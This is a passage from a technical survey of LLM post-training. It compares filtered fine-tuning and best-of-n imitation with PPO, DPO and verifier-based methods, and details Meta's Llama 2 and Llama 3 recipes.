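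The project's PPO baseline never worked. In nine runs with different settings, its reward stayed flat or fell, and some models ended up repeating a single word. The students concluded that filtering may be more stable, which fits their results, but they had no working PPO model to compare it with. They also report that PPO improved the model's scores on tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but in their figures it improved on the SFT model they started from only in harmlessness, from 0.638 to 0.655. Filtering lowered all three scores relative to the SFT model.

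The full paper, *SuperHF* (2023), adds a KL penalty to the supervised loss. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the method as combining this penalty with repeated sampling and fine-tuning. The method reached high rewards with little gaming of the reward model when it used the penalty and started from an instruction-tuned model. It generalized at least as well as PPO, both on other tasks and in GPT-4's judgments. The penalty seems to matter more here than in RAFT, perhaps because SuperHF's thousands of small rounds can move a model further than RAFT's dozen large ones.

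### New kinds of prompts, and variety

Average reward on familiar prompts doesn't measure how a model behaves on other prompts. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT, best-of-n and PPO on summarization and instruction following. PPO generalized better than SFT to new inputs, especially those very different from the training data, but it made the model's answers much less varied. They didn't train a model on best-of-n answers, so their results don't show where filtered fine-tuning would fall between SFT and PPO.

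Many of the answers that disappear when variety falls are bad ones, so less variety isn't always a loss. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts only variety among answers that meet a standard of quality. Models trained on preferences scored higher on that measure than SFT models because they produced more good answers overall, even though their wording was more uniform.

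The best available figures on how filtering affects variety come from RAFT, where the result depended on the sampling temperature. Dong and colleagues measured the share of two-word sequences in the model's answers that were distinct. It was 0.250 for the SFT model and 0.262 after PPO. After RAFT with 8 answers per prompt, it was 0.230 when they sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.263 at 1.0. These figures measure variety across many prompts, so a model could score well while giving almost the same answer every time to any one prompt.

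### Why the trained model falls short of best-of-n

Before RAFT training, single answers from the SFT model had an average reward of 0.77, and the best of 32 averaged 3.43. After all the rounds, single answers from the trained model averaged 2.29, so training closed a little over half of that gap.

In theory, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, one round of SFT on best-of-n answers would reproduce best-of-n exactly. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, tried this with the best of 8 answers and found only a marginal improvement over the starting model. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, also got poor results.

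So much data is probably necessary because the model has to learn a small, consistent signal from a lot of incidental text. The divergence of best-of-8 from the starting model is $\log 8 - 7/8$, or about 1.2, so perfect copying would lower the loss on a whole answer by about 1.2. If the answer has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1 each, the total loss is about 100. Nearly all of that loss comes from the particular wording, which has little to do with why the answer scored highest under the reward model.

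The SFT loss also penalizes bad answers only lightly. Best-of-16 returns an answer from the worse half of the model's output about once in 65,000 tries. If a trained model still gives such answers 5% of the time and otherwise matches best-of-16, its SFT loss is only 0.05 above the minimum. The KL divergence in the other direction, from the trained model to best-of-16, averages over the trained model's own answers and is 0.36, so a loss based on it would penalize the remaining bad answers about seven times as heavily.

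Training on the selected answers may be unable to give the model some of the gain from best-of-n sampling. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of sum right 30% of the time, more or less at random. With a perfect scorer, best-of-16 gets it right 99.7% of the time, because the choice is made among finished answers. Training on the correct answers to a few thousand sums won't necessarily teach the model to add. It can more easily teach habits that the selected answers share across prompts, such as their format, tone and length.

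### Closer copies of best-of-n

In mid-2024, three groups published better ways to imitate best-of-n. Unlike plain filtering, all three methods directly make bad answers less likely.

BoNBoN, from Gui and colleagues, trains on the worst of the $n$ answers as well as the best. An answer at percentile $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely under best-of-n as under the starting model. The logarithm of this ratio is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$ for the best of $n$ answers and $-(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n)$ for the worst. For a model that copies best-of-n perfectly, the average gap between the two log-ratios is therefore

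$$G_n = (n-1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right),$$

which is about 18.2 for $n = 8$. BoNBoN trains the model toward this gap. With $y_b$ as the best answer and $y_w$ as the worst, its loss is the average of

$$-\alpha\log\pi(y_b) + (1-\alpha)\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_b)}{\pi_0(y_b)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - G_n\right)^2.$$

With the second term alone, the model can reduce the loss by lowering the probability of both answers, as long as the worse one's falls further. Other answers then become more probable, and Gui and colleagues found that these tended to be very long. The first term, ordinary SFT on the best answer, prevents this. Its weight $\alpha$ was only 0.005 because the second, squared term is much smaller.

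The BoNBoN experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter model with chat prompts and Reddit posts. On the chat prompts, the trained model beat the starting model about 85% of the time, close to the 89% that theory gives for best-of-8. DPO models with similar win rates nearly doubled the average length of the answers. The same reward model ranked the training answers and judged the results, so the test measures how well each method raises that model's scores but doesn't detect errors in them.

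Amini and colleagues instead minimize the KL divergence from the trained model to best-of-n. This is close to maximizing

$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log F(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $F(y)$ is the answer's percentile among the starting model's answers. It is the usual RLHF objective with the logarithm of the percentile in place of the score, and they optimize it with PPO. The value of $n$ is now just a setting, so imitating best-of-100 takes no more samples than imitating best-of-10. The method does need an estimate of the percentiles, for which about 200 sampled answers per prompt were enough.

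On Reddit summaries scored by a separate, larger reward model, this method beat ordinary PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and roughly matched it at 0.75 and 1. It also beat BoNBoN, whose results dropped sharply at the higher temperatures. True best-of-100 still scored higher than all the other methods.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, combine the two directions:

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{BoN}}\,\|\,\pi) + w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{BoN}}).$$

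The first part is SFT on best-of-n answers, and the second is reinforcement learning with the percentile reward. In tests on news summaries with $n = 8$, weighting them equally brought the model close to best-of-n by both measures. With SFT alone, the selected percentiles lagged behind.

The practical version imitates only best-of-2 sampling, from a copy of the model that slowly follows the one in training. Applying best-of-2 repeatedly amounts to best-of-4, best-of-8 and so on, so developers don't have to fix $n$ in advance. For each prompt, the program samples one answer from the model in training and two from the slower copy. It trains the model on the better of the copy's two answers, and penalizes the model's own answer by $\log 16$ if that answer scores below both. For an answer of median quality, this penalty matches the percentile reward on average. Such an answer scores below both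 a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is $\frac14\log 16 = \log 2$.

Sessa and colleagues compared BOND with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. BOND achieved more reward at a given KL divergence at all four penalty strengths they tried. Google used BOND for several open models, including Gemma 1.1. The version it used was a reinforcement learning algorithm that included filtered fine-tuning as one of its terms.

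### Why developers still run the simple version

Plain filtering remains a common baseline because it is hard to get wrong. RAFT has three main settings: the number of prompts per round, the number of answers per prompt and the temperature. In the *SuperHF* course project, Chatain and colleagues left a dozen PPO settings at their default values, tuned several others, and still failed to raise the reward.

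Another reason is that filtering needs less memory. It can load the chat model to sample, replace it with the reward model to score, and load the chat model again to train, so any team that can run SFT on a model can also run filtering on it. PPO needs all four of its models in memory at once. Dong and colleagues couldn't run PPO with a 7-billion-parameter reward model on their eight 48-gigabyte graphics processors.

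The advantage in time is smaller and less certain. On the same hardware, RAFT took 5 hours with 8 answers per prompt and 7 hours with 32, compared with 8.7 hours for the fastest PPO run. But Dubois and colleagues found that sampling for best-of-n and expert iteration used more computation than anything else they did. Filtering may need a lot of computation at 1,000 answers per prompt, though it needs little at 8 or 32.

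Because sampling and training are separate, the selected answers can also train other models. Dong and colleagues used LLaMA's selected answers to train GPT-Neo, an older model with 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-Neo's average reward rose from −1.23 to 0.74, compared with 0.21 when RAFT trained it on its own answers. Developers can also read the training set before using it and test whether the reward model contributed anything to it.

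### Training on randomly chosen answers

A model trained on filtered answers may improve because of the extra training itself, rather than the reward model's choices. For instance, the training could make the format of its answers more consistent. Lambert's companion code for the textbook controls for this with grade-school mathematics problems. It generates and scores one pool of answers, then trains one model on the highest-scoring answer to each problem and another on a random answer to each. If the first model doesn't outperform the second, either the reward model can't distinguish good answers from bad ones, or the pool offers too little to choose from.

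One might expect training on random answers to do nothing at all. Averaged over the model's own answers, the SFT gradient is zero at the start of training:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla\sum_y\pi(y) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. But this holds only for samples at a temperature of 1, and many developers use a lower one. If a model gives one of two answers 60% of the time, it gives that answer 64% of the time at a temperature of 0.7. Training on random samples at that temperature would make the common answer more common without any reward model. When the common answer is usually right, accuracy rises.

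The code has a second pair of models, one trained on the highest-scoring answers in the whole pool and the other on random answers from it. This comparison is harder to interpret because the two models differ in which prompts they saw as well as in how good the answers were. The highest-scoring answers come mostly from prompts whose answers tend to score high, while the random answers cover all prompts about equally. Random answers to the same prompts as the highest-scoring ones would be a better control.

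The control reuses the pool, so it needs only one more SFT run. None of the comparisons with PPO described above included it. In AlpacaFarm, it could have shown whether the small gain from expert iteration with human labels came from selecting the answers or just from further training.

### Whether the training has to be online

In online training, such as PPO, the model keeps generating new answers for scoring as it learns. In offline training, such as DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, all the data exist beforehand. One round of filtering falls between the two, because the model generates the answers itself, but only before its training on them begins.

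It is a little puzzling that online training helps, because all the developers' information about people's preferences is in the comparisons. A reward model can at best preserve that information, and sampling new answers adds none. Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, examined several explanations and found most support for one based on judging being simpler than writing. Checking whether a limerick rhymes, for example, is much simpler than writing one, so a model can learn to check from fewer examples. In two-stage training, the reward model learns the simpler task from the comparisons, and the second stage then has to consider only policies that are best according to some simple reward model, whereas offline training has to search among all policies with the same limited data.

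This is a good argument for using a reward model and fresh samples, but filtering uses both, so it is not a reason to prefer PPO to several rounds of filtering. If the argument is right, the advantage should also shrink on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing it.

Other results suggest that the advantage is less general. In AlpacaFarm's simulation, offline DPO had the same win rate as PPO. Gui and colleagues argue that the gap between online and offline methods may be artificial, because best-of-n is already nearly optimal for winning comparisons and an offline loss can learn it. But they compared BoNBoN only with other offline methods, and in tests by Amini and colleagues, an online method imitated best-of-n better. Sessa and colleagues found that the reward leveled off when the model imitated best-of-n from a fixed starting model, but kept rising when the target was updated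 along with the model.

Training can become unstable when each round's model supplies the answers for the next round and also becomes the reference point for the penalty. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyzed this setup in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, for DPO and a related loss but not for filtering. If the updates are too aggressive and nearly all the data come from the current model, the model can collapse onto a few answers. If preferences are circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, it can swing between answers without settling. Smaller updates, some data from other sources and a reference model that changes less between rounds keep the process stable.

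## 2023 and 2024: Meta's chat models, from Llama 2 to Llama 3

Meta tried repeated filtering on a far larger scale than in any of these experiments. It released Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models, in July 2023. Meta trained the first four versions with filtering alone and added PPO in the fifth. For Llama 3, a year later, it dropped PPO, used filtering to supply answers for SFT, and ended each round with DPO.

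### From demonstrations to comparisons

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) began supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with public instruction data, but found much of it too uniform or too poor for dialogue. They got better results by replacing millions of these examples with a few thousand from Meta's own annotators. They then compared 180 human-written answers with samples from the SFT model and found that the samples were often just as good. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and had the annotators spend their time on preference comparisons instead.

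For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers and had to choose one. Meta generated the answers with two versions of the model, at different temperatures, so that they would differ more. The annotator also rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, more than eight times as many as in Anthropic's public dataset. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, because Meta kept adding annotators and they became faster with practice.

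Annotators compared answers in weekly batches, so they could judge the newest models before each round of training, which kept the reward models up to date. But as the models improved, their answers became harder to choose between, and the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" rose sharply over the 14 weeks.

### Two reward models and a margin

An answer can be helpful but unsafe, such as detailed instructions for making a bomb, so Meta gave annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model for each. The two models learned different things. On helpfulness comparisons where one answer was significantly better, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotator 80.7% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the safety model.

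Both reward models started from chat model checkpoints so that they would have the chat model's knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge might give high scores to false statements.

Touvron and colleagues added a margin $m$ to the usual ranking loss, with a size that depends on the annotator's rating:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - m\big).$$

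Suppose the chosen answer is significantly better and the reward model scores it 1 point higher. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1 it is 0.69, and with a margin of 3 it is 2.13, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta tested both sizes on its helpfulness comparisons:

| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
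|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gain was at most 1.6 percentage points on the clearest pairs and about half a point overall. The margin also pushed scores toward both extremes, and Touvron and colleagues warn that PPO can be sensitive to such changes. Filtering should be less affected because it uses only the order of the scores.

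The final helpfulness reward model chose the answer people preferred in 80.7% of pairs rated "significantly better" and 54.7% of those rated "negligibly better", where guessing would give 50%. It averaged 63.2%, and GPT-4 got 58.6% on the same test. InstructGPT's reward models got 72.4%, but the scores are not directly comparable because the test sets differ and Meta's contained many pairs of nearly equal answers. Mistakes on close pairs do little harm in filtering, because it hardly matters which of two equally good answers the model trains on.

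### Filtering in rounds

In each round, Meta sampled answers to every prompt from its newest 70-billion-parameter chat model, scored them with the best reward model available, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer. The paper doesn't give the number of answers per prompt, but its charts go up to 100. They show that the gap between the highest and median reward grows with the number of samples. This gap is the most that training on the best answer could gain over training on a typical one.

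The best sampling temperature changed during training. For a model that had already been through RLHF, the maximum reward among 10 to 100 samples was highest at a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3. Training makes a model's answers more alike, so it probably takes a higher temperature to get varied samples for the reward model to choose from. Tuning the temperature only once, on the SFT model, may therefore make later rounds less effective.

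The loss of variety also depended on the prompt. Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each of 10 creative and 10 factual prompts at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. After RLHF, higher temperatures still produced more varied answers to creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, but the model increasingly gave the same answer to factual prompts at any temperature. This narrowing is fairly desirable, since a question about a capital city has only one right answer.

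Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for filtering. Meta trained the smaller chat models on the large model's selected answers. This avoided sampling from each smaller model and let them learn from better answers than they could write. Dong and colleagues had already found that GPT-Neo improved more when trained on a stronger model's selected answers than on its own. However, the smaller models never trained on their own mistakes or best attempts, and Meta left studying the effect of this to future work.

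### The model that forgot how to rhyme

Up to the third version, Meta trained each model only on answers from the version before it. Scores kept improving, but Touvron and colleagues noticed from reading the outputs that the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, they added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data. They report, without giving figures, that this considerably improved performance and fixed the problem.

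They don't say exactly what caused the loss, but repeated selection can easily cause it. Each new version started from the base model, so skills learned in earlier rounds could carry over only through the training data. Suppose four out of five poems rhyme at first, and the reward model's scores make a rhyming poem half as likely to be selected as one that doesn't rhyme. The odds of rhyming fall from 4:1 to 2:1 after one round, 1:1 after two and 1:2 after three. Even if the bias is hard to notice in one round, it can remove most of a skill over several. Including answers from earlier rounds in the training data slows this decline because more of them rhyme.

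Average reward might not reveal such a loss, especially if few prompts are for poems or the reward model doesn't give rhyme higher scores. Developers who filter repeatedly need separate tests for particular skills and have a reason to keep their old samples.

### Sampling with a better prompt

Filtering can only select from the sampled answers, but developers can improve those answers by changing the prompt. For some risky requests, Meta added an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", sampled an answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. The instruction sometimes made good answers vaguer, so Meta trained on the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it above the original.

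Meta used a similar method to make the model keep following instructions throughout a conversation. Early versions would stop playing an assigned character after a few turns. Touvron and colleagues attached the instruction to every user message while sampling responses, then trained the model with the instruction only in the first message. In a human evaluation, the original model referred correctly to its assigned character or hobby 10% of the time by the fourth turn and never by the sixth. The retrained model did so every time, up to turn 20.

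### What PPO added

In the fifth version, Meta applied PPO to a checkpoint already trained by filtering. The reward came from the helpfulness model unless the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, in which case it came from the safety model. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations, and each took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so a full run lasted roughly 18 to 37 hours. PPO was also harder to engineer than filtering. Splitting the model's weights across processors made training fast but slowed generation about twentyfold, until Meta gathered the weights on each machine before sampling.

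Meta published a chart of each version's win rate against ChatGPT, judged once by its own reward models and once by GPT-4. In *LLM Training*, an article in his newsletter Ahead of AI, Sebastian Raschka points out that the fifth version did better with PPO than without it. He would have liked to see a model trained with PPO and no filtering.

The chart also lacks a model that got one more round of filtering with the same reward models, which would be a more useful comparison for judging what PPO contributes. The PPO version had more training than the filtered checkpoint it started from, so the chart doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from PPO and how much from further optimization. Touvron and colleagues say that repeated rounds make the two methods more similar.

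Both judges in the chart are AI models. Meta's reward models supplied the score that PPO was maximizing, so they would be expected to score the PPO version higher. GPT-4 is more independent, and it preferred the final model to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT on 36% of about 4,000 other prompts and called 31.5% ties, which is close to parity. The model's win rate rose to 44% when Meta removed the system prompt it had given ChatGPT, so the result also depended on the setup.

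The chart is therefore decent evidence that PPO can improve a model after several rounds of filtering, but weak evidence that the improvement required PPO.

### Llama 3 moves filtering into SFT

Meta still used SFT, rejection sampling, DPO and PPO to train the first Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, according to the article *Llama 3* in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. By July, when it published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta had dropped PPO.

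In the published recipe, Meta trained the reward model before the SFT model. For each prompt that annotators had written, a recent chat model generated between 10 and 30 answers, and the reward model picked the best. The chat model was usually the best one from the previous round, or the best one for a particular skill such as coding. Meta fine-tuned the pre-trained model on the selected answers, together with synthetic data for specific skills and a small amount of human-written data, and then trained it with DPO. The team repeated this cycle six times, collecting new comparisons and new answers each time.

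The first and fourth stages of the original pipeline have more or less merged here. Filtered answers from the previous model now replace those that a person would once have written.

With 1.4 million comparisons already collected for Llama 2, Meta could also be more selective about preference data. It discarded pairs of similar answers and kept those in which one answer was rated "significantly better" or "better" than the other. It removed the margin from the loss because the margin helped less as the data grew. Annotators could now edit the answer they had chosen, which gave some prompts a third answer ranked above the other two.

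The answer that the reward model picked as the best of 30 could still be a poor one, so Meta also cleaned up its training data. In early rounds, it found too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies in the data, and wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. It also checked whether each example's reward model score was in the top quarter and whether a Llama model gave the example full marks. The two checks often gave different results. Meta kept the examples that passed either one, because this found the most good data on an internal test.

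When Meta used a Llama model to judge code and kept only examples with full marks for correctness and style, benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter removed many of the hardest prompts. Meta solved the problem by revising the answers to some of those prompts until they passed. It skipped rejection sampling for tool use, such as calling a search engine, because it had seen no gain.

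In early coding experiments, training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own data didn't help and could even hurt, although the same data improved the smaller models. The selection needed information that the model didn't already have, so Meta ran the generated programs and showed the model any errors to correct. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction.

### How DPO works

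DPO uses the same comparisons as a reward model, but trains the chat model on them directly. It starts from the solution to the KL-penalized objective, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. So any policy is the optimal policy for some reward, and that reward can be read off from how much the policy has raised or lowered each answer's probability. $Z(x)$ is impossible to compute in practice, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the ordinary ranking loss gives the DPO loss, with $y_c$ as the chosen answer and $y_r$ as the rejected one:

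$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

At the start, $\pi$ equals $\pi_0$, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Meta set $\beta$ to 0.1. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the expression in parentheses is 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. The ratio between the two probabilities has then grown about 22,000-fold, but if each answer has 200 tokens, the probability of each token has changed by only about 2.5% on average.

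The gradient shows how DPO differs from filtered fine-tuning. Writing $\Delta$ for the expression in parentheses, each training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_r \mid x)\big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the SFT update on the chosen answer. The second term makes the rejected answer less likely, which filtering never does directly. As in reward model training, the factor in front shrinks as the model learns to distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one.

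As with BoNBoN, training can reduce the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. To prevent this, Meta added an SFT term on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2. It also left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. Both answers contain the same end marker, for instance, so the loss pushes its probability up in one and down in the other. Meta saw models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly, and suspected that this conflict was the cause.

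DPO doesn't sample during training, so its pairs can become outdated as the model changes. For DPO, Meta mostly used the newest comparisons of answers from the best models of the previous round, while the reward model trained on all the comparisons. Because people labeled the DPO pairs, this final stage didn't directly optimize the reward model's score, though Meta had already used the reward model to select the answers for SFT.

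### DPO against PPO

Meta tried PPO for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that DPO needed less computation than PPO for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval, but gives no figures for the comparison. According to the paper's introduction, more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale.

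Interconnects quotes a member of the post-training team who said that the simple loop also made results reproducible and let separate groups work on coding or mathematics and feed their data into the same process. Those are good reasons for a large company to choose a method, even if another could produce a slightly better model.

In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) compared filtering, PPO and DPO, all on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. Filtered fine-tuning used only the best answer. For their own method, they ran DPO on those of the 120 possible pairs of answers that had a large enough gap in reward. GPT-4 judged the results on the MT-Bench and AlpacaEval benchmarks.

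Their method did best, followed by DPO on just the best and worst answers to each prompt. Plain filtering did rather poorly. The researchers suggest that it wastes the other 15 answers and may overfit in its single round of SFT. Setting the gap threshold too low could also hurt, because it let in pairs of answers that were nearly equal in quality.

Training on pairs of the model's own best and worst answers also beat DPO on the same number of original human-labeled pairs. This was true even when the reward model had learned from those same human labels, so the advantage came from using the model's own answers rather than from additional human judgments.

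The PPO result is harder to interpret. PPO beat everything except the two leading DPO methods when the prompts came from Anthropic's dataset, but its MT-Bench score fell with WebGPT's single-turn questions, mainly in the second turn of the test conversations. Khaki and colleagues trained PPO with LoRA for 150 to 200 steps and a KL penalty of 0.2, compared with Meta's 0.005 to 0.01 for Llama 2-Chat. The penalties aren't directly comparable because the reward scales may differ, but this was a small PPO run with a strong KL penalty.

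Researchers with more resources tended to report the opposite. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Lambert says people in industry claimed in private conversations that PPO beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average". Lambert and colleagues built their own PPO implementation to try to reproduce the advantage on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. After that work, Lambert concluded in Interconnects that DPO scales more easily but online reinforcement learning can reach better results.

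Private claims are poor evidence, especially when nobody names the benchmarks. Published scores from this period also need caution. In *How RLHF works, part 2* on Interconnects, Lambert complains of papers in which a 7-billion-parameter model appeared to beat GPT-4, which he considered impossible through RLHF alone.

Lambert's conclusion still fits most of the evidence. DPO matched PPO in AlpacaFarm's simulation and beat it in Khaki and colleagues' small runs, so a team with limited time would reasonably choose DPO. PPO can respond to new mistakes during training, but only helps once a team has it working well. Llama 3 is the main counterexample, since Meta had plenty of resources and still found DPO better. Meta's six rounds of new comparisons may have given DPO much of the benefit of online training.

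### How open recipes divide the work

Other companies used similar loops in 2024, with different algorithms. Interconnects counts five rounds of preference training for Llama 2, six for Llama 3.1 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron, and suggests that the rounds are partly practical, since annotation companies deliver data in batches. Apple also selected the best answer to each prompt for SFT, from samples by many different models, but followed it with an online reinforcement learning algorithm, where Llama 3 used DPO.

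Tülu 3, also from 2024, is a fully open example with three stages. Lambert's RLHF Book gives their approximate sizes:

| Stage | Training data | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 million examples, mostly written by models such as GPT-4o | General instruction following, with a basis in mathematics and coding |
| DPO | 1 million preference pairs, including the model's own answers | Better conversation, and further gains in the same skills |
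| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 10,000 prompts | Skills with checkable answers, such as mathematics |

Stronger models supply the SFT answers, and DPO learns from both the better and the worse answer in each pair, so none of these stages is filtered fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is the smallest stage, and it improved the model's mathematics without damaging its other abilities. Lambert gives this as one reason why reinforcement learning has lasted despite simpler alternatives, but says the literature doesn't explain well why it leaves other abilities intact.

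Developers relied more on reinforcement learning in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 used filtering between two stages of reinforcement learning to collect SFT data from a model that had already learned to reason. Rufus-Air (Chang et al., September 2026) follows SFT with seven stages of reinforcement learning and uses neither DPO nor filtered fine-tuning. It also filters the prompts, dropping those the model already solves and, in most stages, those it never solves. This concentrates training on problems from which the model can still learn.

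Rufus-Air's results show that forgetting isn't limited to filtering. The coding-agent stage raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 65.6 to 67.8, but the score was back at 65.6 two stages later, at the end of the pipeline. The change is small and may be noise, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their order of stages doesn't protect earlier gains, because every stage updates the same parameters.

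A newer approach trains separate specialist models and then combines them. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) describes how developers start from a shared SFT model and train one specialist for each domain. A single student model then generates its own answers and learns from the specialists' predictions for them. MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, introduced this method, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it. Llama 2's smaller models also learned from a larger one, but by training on its finished answers. The new method lets the student learn from its own mistakes, but it requires running the specialists during training.

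### What the leading labs don't publish

These recipes come mostly from developers who release their models' weights. According to the RLHF Book, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, but their developers haven't released the full details. Outsiders don't know the mix of data, the reward models or how often the developers retrain on selected answers. Even companies that release weights often leave out details another team would need to repeat the training. Chang and colleagues complain that post-training reports tend to resemble system cards, which describe a finished model's abilities and risks, more than instructions.

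Lambert cites rough estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computation in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pre-training fell from 67% to 7%. Lambert attributes reinforcement learning's heavy use of computation to tasks that last hours or days, longer contexts, language models used as graders, and the monitoring of models' reasoning. The post-training category would also include sampling answers for filtering, but the figures don't show how much of this sampling the companies still do.

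## Tasks with checkable answers: filtering compared with GRPO

Much of the reinforcement learning in recent post-training uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or coding problems with unit tests. This program, called a verifier, replaces the reward model and usually scores a correct answer 1 and an incorrect one 0. A verifier has no learned bias toward long or flattering answers, so these tasks allow a cleaner comparison of filtering with reinforcement learning.

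A reward model always ranks one of twenty answers highest, even if all of them are bad, but a verifier may pass none, and then the prompt contributes nothing to training. It may also pass eighteen without indicating which is best. A pass means the same thing for every prompt, so the arbitrary zero point of reward model scores is no longer a problem. But a filter that keeps every correct answer will collect mostly answers to easy prompts.

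A verifier can still reject a correct answer if it fails to find that answer in the text. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, first used a rule that accepted only one exact format for the last line. Out of 49,600 sampled answers to arithmetic problems, the rule marked 3,326 correct ones wrong, and the model had actually solved nearly a quarter of the problems that looked hard. A verifier can also accept a lucky guess. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 30% of five-way multiple-choice questions and guesses on the rest. It gets 44% right, and about a third of those correct answers come with bad reasoning, which training on the filtered answers would then reinforce.

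### Filtering with a verifier, 2022 to 2024

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, on its own reasoning. They showed the model a few worked examples, had it reason through each training question, and kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer. They then trained the original model on this reasoning, used the newly trained model to answer the questions again, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 36.6% with worked examples alone to 68.8%. Training the model to answer without reasoning gave 60.0%.

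This loop stalls once the model solves no new problems, because it learns nothing from the ones it fails. For those, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and trained it on the reasoning without the hint. That raised accuracy to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger. Hints made little difference on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They also make it easier to reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and *Beyond Human Data* reports that such solutions increased substantially in early tests.

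STaR took only one answer per question. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and named the method rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT). They kept a solution only if its calculations and final answer were correct, and removed any that repeated another solution's list of equations. They added the rest to the human-written solutions and trained the base model again. This raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 35.9% to 41.7%.

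The 33-billion-parameter model didn't improve at all, although 89 of its 100 solutions to a typical problem were correct. Those solutions were too similar, with fewer than three distinct lists of equations per problem, compared with more than five for the smaller model. The variety of correct solutions therefore mattered more than their number. Pooling solutions from several models increased the variety and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 49.3%.

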